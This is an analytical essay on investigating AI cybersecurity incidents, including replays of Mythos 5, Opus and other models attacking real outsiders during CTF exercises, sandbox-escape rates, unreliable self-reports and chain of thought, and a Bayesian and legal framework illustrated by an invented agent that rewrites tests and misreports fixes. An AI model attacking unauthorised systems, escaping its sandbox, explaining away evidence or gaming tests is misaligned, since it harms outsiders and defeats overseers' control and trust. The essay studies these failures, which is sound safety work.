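The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It never stopped without a reminder, and when it was given one, whether it stopped depended on how recent the reminder was.

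| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

All four rates are multiples of 5%, so each may come from 20 replays. If so, the 95% intervals are about 70% to 97% for a reminder that comes last and 22% to 61% for one that is three turns old. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall drop, though it could easily explain the differences among the last three rows. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity outweighs the instruction, and calls this a "momentum effect". It saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

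These replays make the claim about Mythos 5 much more specific. It continued attacking despite strong evidence that the target was real, but it mostly stood down when someone told it so plainly, so "it attacks real people" would be too broad.

### Different triggers in different models

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had already recognised that its target was a real company. Adding a domain registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model went on to interact with the company's systems, from about 69% of replays to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and almost all of the remaining interactions involved reading data rather than changing it or breaking in. A firm note prohibiting access in the user's turn reduced the rate to zero.

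The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays for each version. If so, the intervals would be about 55% to 80% with no added evidence and 13% to 36% with the banner, so the banner's effect is clear. By the rule of three, the observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Opus 4.7 seems to have responded to whether it had permission but not to whether the company was real. A developer would need to fix a different fault in each model.

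In the original run, the internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted it at that moment and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. The original transcript alone would therefore be misleading, because it suggests that the model behaves well once it understands the situation. If every further ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If runs that don't stop early tend never to stop, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

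The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning, which is called prefilling. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the company was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. It backed off 14% of the time with a neutral opening and 5.5% of the time with no opening, so prefilling may itself have changed its behaviour. The neutral opening is therefore the right comparison for the other two, because without it an investigator could not separate the effect of the opening's content from the effect of prefilling.

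Another change to the instructions told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it then abandoned the exercise within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When the researchers restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether its surroundings were real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. This suggests that being unable to quit was one of the trigger conditions. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint's transcript fits this, since that model tried to abort its task eight times but another configuration error prevented it.

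### Putting other models in the same position

If every model would have attacked from action 67, the transcript would be a better explanation for the attack than anything specific to Mythos 5. So Anthropic gave the transcript to other models and recorded their next turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays. Opus 4.8 declined in about 80%, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them.

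Mythos 5.1 declined in about three-quarters or more of replays on all three transcripts. Opus 5 always declined on Mythos 5's transcript but almost never on the research model's. A model's behaviour at one decision point may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour at another.

On all three transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript was the least likely to decline, or nearly so. This is partly expected, because Anthropic picked these transcripts for the harm in them. But the other models may also have declined more often because they were taking over another model's work. A model that would never have taken the first 66 actions may treat them as odd, or be less inclined to continue in the same direction. Anthropic warns that one turn in another model's transcript does not reliably measure what a model would do if it had done the same job from the start.

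### Rebuilding the situation from scratch

Anthropic built new CTF exercises that contained none of the earlier misconduct. Each could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, onto a simulated internet meant to look real. An auditor model ran each scenario using an internal version of Petri, and the researchers counted the runs in which the tested model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

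Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic gives these figures "out of 150 runs", which could mean 150 for each model or 150 in total. An equal split of 150 would give each model 50 runs, so every percentage would be an even number, which rules out 31% and 33%. With 150 runs for each model, all three figures are possible, and the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Model | Runs with severe harm | 95% interval |
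|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 75–87% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 24–39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 26–41% |

Mythos 5 was clearly the worst of the three, and the other two are too close to rank. These intervals are too narrow if many of the runs came from the same few scenarios.

The two newer models did better than Mythos 5 but not better than every model before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Yet two of the real incidents involved Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6, so a rate of about a fifth in a test designed to provoke the behaviour evidently did not rule out interference with real systems.

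The result for Mythos 5 also contrasts with the model's system card, in which Anthropic described its behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 caused severe harm in 39% of the rebuilt runs. The earlier tests may have been accurate about the situations they covered, but Anthropic says it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since made such exercises a standard part of its testing before release.

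Anthropic also checked whether the behaviour occurred outside hacking exercises. It gave models software engineering, data engineering and server maintenance tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. The tendency to try to get past a boundary when a task is otherwise impossible therefore seems to extend beyond hacking, and it was not unusual to Mythos 5.

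### The UK AISI incident

The second incident happened during CTF exercises that UK AISI ran on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unlike Anthropic, UK AISI noticed at the time, when a security alert showed a test machine connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

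Mythos 5 had been in use for at least a month by then, so this incident happened after release. It still removes one excuse for the earlier incident, which was that Anthropic had wrongly told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that UK AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet, so a false statement in the prompt can't explain the UK AISI incident.

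When UK AISI disclosed the incident in August, it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI published a report on its replays on 23 October, the same day that Anthropic published a separate study. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarises the report. The report and Anthropic's study both focus on the most severe run, in which the target was a maintainer of an open-source project.

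Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a compaction summary rather than from the full transcript. Agents on long jobs write these summaries when the transcript becomes too long for them to process. The original summary called real people "personas" and referred to a "sim", so the team rewrote those parts in neutral language. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Each run lasted up to 50 turns and used simulated tools.

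The clarifications did not reduce the attacks. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which by the rule of three suggests a true rate of at least 88%. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with an interval of about 4% to 30%.

The age of the information could explain much of the difference between this result and Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original route every time. Anthropic put the statement in the latest output and watched the next few turns, whereas UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary and watched for up to 50 turns. In Anthropic's replays, instructions became less effective within three turns. The two teams also counted different things, with UK AISI counting preparation for an attack as continuing it. UK AISI's summary still described an attack in progress.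 Järviniemi and colleagues note that a limit on scope would usually come from the user or the system prompt, not a summary.

In Anthropic's October study, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This gap shows that the situation alone did not cause the attack, although the other models were again continuing Mythos 5's work. The other models looked worse when tested with UK AISI's neutral summary, which was less tied to one model's way of writing. Across ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack or prepared to, and Opus 5.5 was the only model in UK AISI's main comparison that never did.

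UK AISI also rebuilt the situation from scratch, in 100 varied scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. Anthropic's rebuilt CTF also included four of the models UK AISI tested.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
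| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different acts, and UK AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. Still, two organisations using different scenarios both found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the other models. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ widely between the columns, so neither column gives a model's general rate of misbehaviour.

Mythos 5's 60% comes from 500 runs, five of each scenario. The interval is about 56% to 64% if the runs were independent and 50% to 69% if each scenario counts only once, so the conclusion is the same either way.

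Some of the low rates may reflect a lack of skill or time rather than restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm. The same was true of Opus 4.8, which also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and this may have cut some attacks short. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

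### From a replay to a disposition

Each of these experiments rules out some explanations other than a standing tendency and leaves others open.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restart before the first harmful act | Momentum from earlier attacks | The model has already left the exercise and is exploring the real internet |
| Replace the transcript with a neutral summary | The influence of the model's own biased wording | The summary describes an attack in progress |
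| Give other models the same starting point | The possibility that any model would attack from there | The other models inherit work they didn't do |
| Rebuild the exercise from scratch | All earlier misconduct | An auditor steers the scenario, and the targets are fake |
| Count the acts in the original runs | The auditor and the fake internet | There are few runs, and some may have influenced others |

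The reminders' fading effect shows that momentum matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in most replays that started at action 58, before it had done any harm. It also attacked outsiders in most of the rebuilt scenarios, which contained no earlier attack for it to continue.

The auditor is a bigger problem for the rates, which Anthropic says are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Anthropic is also unsure how precisely the results rank the models, because the results depend on details of the auditor. Using the same auditor for every model removes only some of this effect, because the auditor responds to what each model does.

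The original UK AISI runs had no auditor trying to provoke misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. This is 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They may not have been, because in one run the model deliberately left account details in public for other agents on the same test to find. The 21% also includes milder acts than the attack on the maintainer. Still, the runs show that the model's tendency to target outsiders in a hard CTF doesn't depend on an auditor.

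Every rebuilt scenario is a simulation, so a model that concludes it is in one is right. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 never did severe harm while writing that both the systems and the people were real. In 76% of its harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but assumed that the people were bots or actors. An auditor's invented messages can easily look artificial, so the rate of harm in these replays may overstate the danger.

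But Mythos 5 had already reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was false, and acted on it. Replays that added evidence that the setting was real tested this directly, and the model's actions changed very little. Models also sometimes conclude during real work that they are in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. It seems best to include the model's conclusion in the trigger conditions. The claim would then be that Mythos 5 tends to attack outsiders when a task is otherwise impossible and it can persuade itself that the outsiders aren't real. Anthropic's search of its training records did not establish why training produced a model that persuades itself so easily.

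Evaluation awareness can instead lower the rates. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of UK AISI's rebuilt runs, so evaluation awareness probably did little to lower its rate. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often, and UK AISI can't tell how far their lower rates reflect better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly wrote that its tools' outputs were fabricated. UK AISI therefore left it out of its main analysis of the replayed incident.

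All these results come from models running without the filters Anthropic normally uses in its generally available products. Anthropic applied the cyber filters from three of those products to the three transcripts it had studied in depth. Each filter would have ended the session within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the researchers ran the filters on only the models' actions, more than 40% of turns in each transcript still triggered them. A product with such a filter would hide the tendency in the model's weights. The filters would also stop most outsiders from replaying the Mythos 5 transcript, even though Anthropic has published it.

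Two organisations ran Mythos 5 many times, from several starting points, and it attacked outsiders far more often than most other models did. If they tested the same weights that Anthropic deployed in June, the model had the same probabilities of attacking on the same inputs on release day. This would show that it already had the tendency then, regardless of when the first incident happened. The main gap is that, outside UK AISI, nearly everything known about the weights and the transcripts comes from Anthropic.

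METR could help close that gap. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR's access covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In October, UK AISI said it was also sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR. With that access, METR could check when each run took place and which weights it used, and search for attacks that Anthropic's scans had missed.

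## What the model says about itself

While Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish malicious code on the real internet, it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators can treat such a statement as behaviour without having to believe it, because the transcript shows that the model wrote it in that situation. They can also treat it as testimony about something else, such as what the model believed or what it would do next time, but only if the model's statements about those things are reliable.

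Developers rely on the model's answers to questionnaires, its answers to questions asked during a task, and its chain of thought.

### The argument against questionnaires

A questionnaire describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a few answers to choose from. One item in the TrustLLM test casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers reveal a deployed system's tendencies only if they carry over to what the model does inside a scaffold, and if its behaviour in the situations tested carries over to the many it will meet in use.

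They mainly dispute the first assumption, arguing that an agent's situation differs from a questionnaire in four ways. An agent receives long, untidy input instead of a short description that highlights the moral issue. It builds its own actions out of tools instead of picking an option. It works over many steps and reacts to the results. Its scaffold also gives it memory and prompts it to plan. Asking the coding agent "Would you rewrite a failing test?" recreates almost none of the conditions it faces when three repairs have failed and the test file is open.

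Some of their evidence is strong. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and two conflicting predictions about the same situation can't both be right. In other studies they cite, models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents. Other evidence is less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, which shows that a scaffold can make a model more capable, but not that it changes what the model is inclined to do.

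The argument gives good reasons to expect questionnaires to fail, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that whether they do is an open empirical question. If every model behaved somewhat worse as an agent than its answers suggested, a questionnaire could still identify the worst model. They therefore want anyone who relies on a questionnaire to validate it, for example by checking that it detects models deliberately trained to misbehave.

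### Do models know their own tendencies?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations and 12 model entries from six developers, counting three frontier models twice, with and without reasoning. Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs under many conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of several exam subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in each condition, then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the real rates, and 0 would mean that they were useless for telling which conditions had higher rates.

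| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
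| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Extra information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. Its predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general, and they fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, rather than knowledge of themselves. However, when the models saw the exact questions, combining their answers with other models' behaviour gave slightly better predictions than that behaviour alone, though this could reflect a better reading of the questions.

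Asking a model about itself mostly made the answer more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results. On PropensityBench, where agents choose between a safe tool and a forbidden one, models underestimated their own rates by 42 points on average. Asking which of two situations would bring out more of the behaviour worked better than asking for a rate, with a correlation of 0.22.

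These results support the conclusion of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, but only partly support their explanation. Predictions from a description had correlations between −0.11 and 0.06 on four text-only evaluations, and between 0.00 and 0.19 on four that involved agents. If the scaffold were the main problem, models should have predicted their behaviour well in plain text and badly as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for models that only chat, but this seems too optimistic for questions that ask a model to predict its own behaviour.

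### Models that call themselves harmful

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) provide the contrary evidence in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe tendencies it learned in training, without seeing examples of them in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Both kinds of data can make a model misbehave more broadly. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

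To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected ten replies to each prompt and scored only the worst. To measure how each model described itself, they asked it to choose between "harmless" and "harmful" and to rate itself in two other ways. They also asked it to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, where each language stood for one of the traits. All scores run from 0 to 1.

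| Models (average of three sizes) | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had an average measured harm score of 0.07 and rated themselves as almost entirely well behaved. Across all 15 versions, measured and self-rated harm had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the more harmful versions generally rated themselves as more harmful.

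The second row of the table is the most worrying for a developer, because the models rated themselves as safe after corrective training but were still fairly harmful. The gap is larger than the average suggests for the two smaller models, which a developer who relied on self-ratings would have released. Measured harm in the full-size trivia model fell to 0.18, so the two smaller ones must still have averaged about 0.56, not far below their average of about 0.67 before the correction.

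The trivia models' ratings can also be explained without self-awareness. A model trained to give wrong answers may call itself harmful because that is the wrong answer, and go back to "harmless" once it has learned to answer correctly. This would explain why the models' self-ratings improved so much more than their behaviour. It explains the code models' ratings less well, since their training contained no false answers to questions. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

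The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model after drastic changes, whereas Blandfort and Pawar compared one model's behaviour across situations. A model could correctly rate itself as harmful overall and still be unable to predict which requests make it behave harmfully. The GPT-4.1 study also lacks a control that proved important in the other study. Nobody asked the misaligned models how harmful AI assistants are in general, and if they had rated every assistant as harmful, their answers would not have been about themselves in particular.

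The remaining disagreement is about how to use the answers. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend asking models about their own safety during and after fine-tuning, alongside behavioural tests. Blandfort and Pawar would treat any such answer as a generic forecast that needs checking. A sudden rise in self-rated harm after a stage of training is a useful warning that is easy to obtain, and it is a good reason to run more tests, but a low rating does not justify cutting back on testing.

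### Anthropic's corrected explanation

A chain of thought seems more trustworthy than a questionnaire because the model writes it while doing the task. But it explains the model's action only if it influenced that action and includes the considerations that mattered. Training also must not have taught the model to write reasoning that pleases a grader. Anthropic can't fully rule this out for the models whose reasoning it mistakenly exposed to its scoring software.

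Anthropic's first account of its cybersecurity incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), shows what can go wrong. Published on 30 July, it said that Claude had attacked real systems largely because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. The prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so this belief was "arguably" reasonable. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it criticised Mythos 5 for going to such lengths to publish its package, whatever it believed. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported as fact that Claude had acted while "believing it was still operating inside the simulation".

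In September, Anthropic withdrew this reading. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. It now regards those statements as biased reasoning.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the original model had clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies about every output, but nobody had asked the original model. In 27% of actions, its reasoning didn't address whether the evidence was real.

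A fairer comparison uses the 72% of actions in which the reasoning described the output as simulated. The copies described at most 21% of the outputs that way, so silence doesn't explain the gap. But the copies saw the outputs without the surrounding context, which included the false statement about internet access. That context could reasonably lead a model to interpret the same output differently. The gap therefore shows that context changed how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence, but not that its interpretation was unreasonable.

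The model's handling of the strongest evidence is more damaging. At action 81, it noted that a registration page's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then dismissed the possibility that this was the real internet. Its reasons included that it did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' identities), which were genuine, and that the systems' date was 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In replays with edited evidence, it could be led to write that its target might be real without changing what it did, so its stated belief was a poor explanation for its actions.

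The transcript shows that Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that would have required it to stop. The chain of thought is good evidence of this tendency because the tendency is a way of reasoning. It does not prove that the model knew the truth. Concluding that from three remarks would repeat the July mistake in reverse, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

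### Questions in the middle of a task

Investigators can also stop a stored transcript at a chosen point, insert a question and let the model answer. Unlike a questionnaire, this puts the model in the actual situation. The answer counts as testimony only if it doesn't depend much on the question's wording or its apparent audience, and if it matches what the model goes on to do. Mythos 5's answers met none of these conditions well.

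Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be causing real harm, and the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. The rate rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, though it doesn't consider the effect large. The word "private" may also have suggested to the model that it had something to confess. The model had the same evidence in both cases, so at least one of the two rates is a poor measure of how it judged that evidence.

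The timing of the question mattered even more. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. The rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. After the model summarised its own transcript to save space, the rate rose to about 40%. An investigator who asked at only one point could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on when they asked.

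Asking the model to explain its actions was inconclusive. In one exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across the cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it backed away from that admission in 56% and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, first said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. This is correct, but the follow-up strongly suggested that answer, so the concession is weak evidence that the model knew this during the attack.

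The internal research model is the clearest case of a model whose actions differed from what it said. Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do. Its answers may have been sincere, but they did not help predict whether it would stop.

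Anthropic still says that it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a reason to expect fewer technical mistakes, but these are the methods that depend on the model's honesty and self-knowledge. Where the model's account of what it would do differs from what it does in the replays, the replays are better evidence.

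### Asking about an earlier checkpoint

A model's statement today is even weaker evidence about an earlier checkpoint. The model answers only from its current weights and the prompt, and later training may have changed its behaviour and its self-description by different amounts. In the realigned trivia models, the self-description improved much more than the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found a different mismatch when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of their recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

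A successor can also be much more likely than the original model to call the original's reasoning biased. Anthropic showed Mythos 5's transcript to several models and asked whether the reasoning in it was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes almost every time, but Mythos 5 itself said yes in only about 23% of answers. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 and questioned only its successor, it would not have learned that the original model rarely agreed. The successors' answers are useful as a review of the transcript, but they are not first-hand reports of what Mythos 5 thought. A later model may also have read about the incident in its training data and could be repeating press coverage.

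Asking the archived checkpoint avoids these problems because, with the original prompt and settings, it answers as it would have when the developer saved it. A developer can also put the same questions to a series of checkpoints to see when the answers changed. The answers may still be too favourable, and they probably don't reflect any special knowledge of the model's own habits, but the developer can now check them against the checkpoint's behaviour.

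For the coding agent, the developer could load the weights released in March and restart them 200 times from the moment the third repair has failed. In 100 of the restarts, it would ask the agent whether it is about to change the test. In the other 100, it would only watch, so that the question can't influence the behaviour. If the agent said yes 5 times when asked and changed the test 40 times when left alone, the 40 changes would be the evidence that the March weights tended to cheat at that point. The gap between the two counts would show how badly the agent's answers understated the problem.

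## How much proof is enough, and for whom

Anyone who can load the released weights can run the model and count how often it shows the behaviour, but most people who need an answer can't do this. Injured users, journalists and many regulators have to work from logs, published tests and other people's reports. Since no single source is likely to be conclusive, they have to judge how much the evidence proves as a whole and whether that is enough for their purpose.

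### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. Here it is the probability of the finding if the disposition predated release, divided by the probability of the same finding if it did not. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that the model had the disposition, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. A model's statement that it never cheats has a ratio close to 1, because a model that cheats would be almost as likely to produce it as one that doesn't. A fair re-run in which the released weights cheat in 40 of 100 jobs has a very large ratio, because weights without the tendency would almost never do that.

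This case and its numbers are invented. A developer released a coding agent on 3 March. In May a reseller fine-tuned it through the developer's service and sold the fine-tuned version to home users. In June a family asked this version to repair their backup program. It rewrote a failing test and reported that the bug was gone, and the program later erased ten years of photographs. The developer blames the reseller's fine-tuning. The family's lawyer suspects that the March version already tended to rewrite tests in at least 5% of jobs in which three honest repairs had failed. The developer has withdrawn that version's weights, so no outsider can run it.

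The lawyer starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, because about a fifth of comparable agents showed this tendency in independent tests. She finds a public code repository with a change dated 10 March, in which the agent altered a failing test and left this out of its summary. She estimates her search had a 50% chance of turning up such a record if the March weights had the tendency, and a 5% chance if they didn't, since a user's odd instructions could also produce one. The ratio is 10. She also finds a magazine review from late March that describes the same behaviour. She puts the chance of such a review at 60% with the tendency and 10% without it, a ratio of 6.

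Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that, whether or not the weights had the tendency, the repository record doesn't change the chance of the review appearing. But the reviewer may have read about the repository and gone looking for altered tests, or simply repeated the story. With the record already public, a review like this might have an 80% chance of appearing if the weights had the tendency and a 40% chance if they didn't, so it would add a factor of only 2.

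| Evidence (invented figures) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before either finding | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Repository record (× 10) | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Record and review, treated as independent (× 10 × 6) | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Record and review, allowing for the overlap (× 10 × 2) | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The lawyer can check the overlap by asking the reviewer for the original transcripts. If the transcripts show different jobs and the reviewer had never heard of the repository, the higher figure is closer to the truth.

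The number of jobs she searched also matters. Suppose a model without the tendency still silently alters a test in 1 of 100,000 jobs. A search of 5,000 jobs would then find a case about 5% of the time, as she assumed, but a search of 300,000 would find one about 95% of the time. A record from the larger search would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.05, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. People who collect alarming examples from the internet seldom know how many jobs they have in effect searched.

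People can also disagree about the starting odds. Someone who thinks that one in 20 comparable agents has the tendency would start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence, allowing for the overlap, would raise their estimate to just 51%.

Evidence against the tendency enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose the developer produces a test from February in which an agent running the March weights rewrote nothing in 60 suitable jobs. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of that record is about 4.6%, and if the rate is near zero, the record is almost certain. The ratio of those chances, about 0.046, would cut the lawyer's 83% to 19%. But if there is an even chance that an agent with the tendency recognises such tests and behaves well in all of them, its chance of a clean record rises to about 52%, and the lawyer's figure would fall only to 72%. The value of a clean record therefore depends heavily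 on whether the developer can show that its tests looked like real work.

### Comparing the result with legal standards

Most civil claims in England and the United States require proof that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious findings, including fraud in many states, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts have not set official percentages for these standards, and judges' estimates differ. In United States v. Fatico (1978), Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, published estimates from the judges of his district, which ranged from about 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

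On those figures, 83% meets the civil and intermediate standards. Only some judges would consider it enough for a criminal conviction, but nearly all would accept 94%. The lawyer's assumption about what one reviewer had read therefore makes no difference in an ordinary civil case but could change the outcome of a criminal one.

Civil courts outside the United States can be stricter. German judges must be fully convinced of a disputed fact, with enough certainty to silence practical doubts, so a probability of 83% might be enough for a US court but not a German one.

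Courts also resist deciding cases on statistics alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. There is a 50.1% chance that a spectator picked at random got in without paying, yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a lawsuit against that person. The lawyer's starting figure is the same kind of statistic. Even if 90% of comparable agents rewrote tests, a court would want evidence about this particular agent.

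The probability that the developer is liable would be lower than 94%, because the family also has to show that the tendency caused the loss, and the reseller's fine-tuning may have turned a slight tendency into a strong one.

### Why a delay needs less proof than blame

How sure someone needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous disposition, D the cost of delaying a sound model, and H the harm from releasing a bad one. Delay is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which means when

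p > D / (D + H).

If a needless delay costs $10 million and a bad release does $190 million of harm, the threshold for delaying release is 5%. The lawyer's starting figure of 20% would have justified a delay before she found any evidence. In a civil claim, wrongly blaming a developer is roughly as bad as wrongly rejecting an injured family's claim, so the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

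OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a delay on modest evidence. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on internal alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI didn't need proof that the model would harm a customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and such decisions should be normal if the threshold is low.

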